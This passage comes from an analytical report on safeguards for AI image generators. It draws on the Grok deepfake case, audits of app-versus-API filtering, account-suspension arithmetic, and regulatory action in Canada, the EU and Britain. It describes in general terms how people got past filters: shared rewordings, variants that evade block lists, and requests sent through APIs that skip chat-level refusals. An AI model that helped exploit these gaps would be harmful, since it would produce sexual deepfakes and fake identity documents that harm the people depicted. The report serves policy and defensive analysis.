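| Persistent abuser | Slows the user down | Raises the cost of each success | Useful for lawsuits and prosecutions | Works until the next rewording |
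| Runs a private model | No effect | No effect | No company has any | No effect |

Output filters are more useful than deterrents for people who request harmful images by accident, because these people have no bad intention to deter. In August 2025, for example, The Verge reported that Grok's image and video tool had produced sexually explicit pictures of Taylor Swift from an otherwise harmless prompt. Refusing to show such images protects both the user and the person depicted.

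The Grok case provides the best evidence on casual users. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. In its samples from 13 and 14 January, after the first restrictions, the share was close to 10%. Determined abusers would have looked for another route, so a fall this large suggests that many users joined in because it was easy. But xAI introduced the block and the subscription requirement on the same day, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Public condemnation may also have put some people off, and the trend may have been fading anyway.

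The case also shows the risk of relying on logs to deter misuse. Users made many of these requests in public threads under their own accounts. The permanent record evidently did not deter them, presumably because they did not expect anyone to act on it. xAI's plan to link misuse to accounts it could ban had the same weakness, because the company had not considered that large numbers of users might make such requests at once.

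Suspension does more against people who keep trying. Take someone whose prompts each have a 3.27% chance of success, the rate that Kharlapenko and colleagues measured for nudity on GPT-Image-2. Now suppose that the service closes an account after five failed prompts. The chance of success before the account closes is

1 − 0.9673⁵ = 0.153

or about 15%, so the person would go through six or seven accounts, on average, for one success. How much that matters depends on the price of an account. If each one requires a paid subscription, the cost adds up, and the payment details may identify the user. Free accounts cost only time, and a group with stolen keys, as Microsoft alleges of Storm-2139, hardly needs to care.

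A limit of five failures would be too strict as a general rule, because lawful users also get refusals. OpenAI measured a 0.7% rate of wrongful refusals for GPT-4o on realistic requests. At that rate, a person who made 1,000 permitted requests would be refused about seven times. A service can reduce this problem by counting only serious violations, or only failures that occur close together.

Persistent abusers can also help others get past filters. The Telegram group could pass a method on to people who would never have found it themselves. Quick repair is therefore valuable, even though it rarely stops the person who found the method. If a service blocks a shared wording within hours, most of those who copied it will fail. xAI instead took 11 days, and OpenAI responded effectively to the June finding only after a journalist called. Mindgard's later variations show the limits of blocking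 one wording at a time, though few casual users would work out such variations themselves.

Different users may also need different responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says that ChatGPT's warnings to people who look for child abuse images are meant partly to point them towards help, and it announces support for police investigators. An interruption may be enough for someone acting on impulse, but to an experienced offender it is just another refusal, and only an investigation is likely to make much difference.

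None of this affects people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they can leave out the filter and no company receives their requests. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, reported in October 2023 that offenders were using such models offline. It had found more than 20,000 AI-generated pictures, not all of them illegal, on one dark-web forum in a single month.

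Illegal images come from large services as well as private models. AI Forensics also recovered about 800 pieces of content made with Grok's app and website, and almost 10% appeared to show very young people in photorealistic sexual scenes. That sample can't establish how common such images were in Grok's total output, and neither it nor the Irish investigations can establish which tools produce most illegal images. But together they are enough to reject the claim that filters on large services are pointless because serious offenders have gone elsewhere. A popular service with weak filters makes the same offence easy for people who would never install their own model.

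### The same model through another route

Protection can also depend on how a person reaches the generator. Many companies offer both a public app and an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' own programs send requests. The two may use the same image model with different checks around it.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that DALL·E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between ChatGPT and the API, so its outside testers, who used both, could get different results. The examples OpenAI published came from ChatGPT, so they don't reliably show what a developer using the API would have seen. One difference is that ChatGPT's chat model could refuse to write a prompt for the image model, whereas a program that sends its prompt directly to the image model skips that step.

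A more recent comparison comes from AI or Not's press release *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), which covers an audit of 16 generators. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated content, so it gains from public concern about fakes. It reported that the apps for ChatGPT, with Images 2.0, and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents showing minors, but both generators fulfilled the same requests through their APIs.

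AI or Not concludes that these companies put their safeguards in the app instead of the model. That fits what OpenAI had disclosed about DALL·E 3. But the audit included only 75 attempts, fewer than five per generator, so some of the difference between app and API could be due to chance.

The headline figure of 92% needs even more caution. It means 69 of the 75 attempts produced an identity document "of some quality", but only five of the 16 generators made documents that could deceive a human reviewer. Three generators made convincing documents of minors in their ordinary apps without any technical workaround. This suggests that there was little or no filter to bypass in these cases, although AI or Not calls the 92% a bypass rate. The audit also did not test whether the documents would pass the automated checks that banks and other businesses use.

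Providers can have good reasons to treat developers differently. A medical or artistic application may need looser rules than a chatbot open to everyone, and its maker may have its own filters. But each company may then rely on the other to check the picture. Checks that the provider places directly before and after the image model cover every route to it, while a refusal by the chat model covers only the chat.

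People could use Grok through its public account on X, a private chat within X, or a separate app and website. xAI applied its new block to the public account on 8 January but to the other two only on 14 January. For six days, a user blocked in public could try the same request in private. xAI had not assessed the risks of the public account separately because it considered the account just another way to use the existing service. The Commissioner disagreed because pictures made through the account went straight to everyone who could read the thread.

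Researchers could count the pictures in public threads, but they could not see what people made in private. Even xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to tell how many harmful deepfakes the app and website had produced. The published estimates, which run into the millions, may therefore reflect the most visible route more than the most dangerous one.

### Who is responsible for the picture?

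X Corp. and xAI argued that the user who writes the prompt, not the company, is responsible for what Grok makes. The Canadian Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. A fake picture of an identifiable person is personal information under Canadian law, and using someone's photograph to make a sexual image requires that person's express consent, which the companies had no process for obtaining.

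The Commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X, but reasoned that a company that cannot check consent needs safeguards strong enough to prevent the pictures, and should have them before launch. Under this demanding standard, having several filters is not enough unless the company can show that they work.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people, because its maker can hardly blame a faulty filter when the product works as intended. A general-purpose generator such as Grok is harder to judge, because its maker offers it for other purposes and forbids this one. Any liability for such a service has to depend on whether a regulator accepts its safeguards as reasonable.

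The ban is only days old, so enforcement decisions have not yet settled that question. Regulators will also have to weigh conflicting measurements, because filters that do well on a fixed set of prompts can still fail against a patient tester. A plausible minimum standard would require the company to block plainly worded requests for prohibited images on every route of access and to fix known faults quickly. Grok would have failed that standard in early January 2026, regardless of its bypass rate.

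British law has so far dealt mainly with what people share. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* under the Online Safety Act in January 2026. It is examining whether the company, which provides X in Britain, met its duties to protect users from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and to keep pornography away from children. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue.

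Whether the law applies also depends on how people use the generator. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explained early in the year that the Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides a search function or produces pornographic material. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images. If the generator made the same picture in a public thread on X and in a private chat, only the first would clearly fall within Ofcom's remit.

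The person who types the request can be liable either way. In January the British government said a law making it a crime to use AI to create intimate images of people without their consent would take effect that week. It also announced plans to ban nudification apps. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigations of X and xAI in February.

Enforcement takes much longer than a picture takes to spread. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a full opportunity to respond before making a final one. In mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation. Its wider rules are also recent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures can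 limit how many people see a picture, but they apply after someone has made it.

The law has also made it difficult to test safeguards against child sexual abuse material. Making such an image is a crime even to test a model, which is one reason researchers use harmless substitutes, such as the children with glasses in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. They could then examine a generator before its release, instead of waiting for illegal pictures to appear online.
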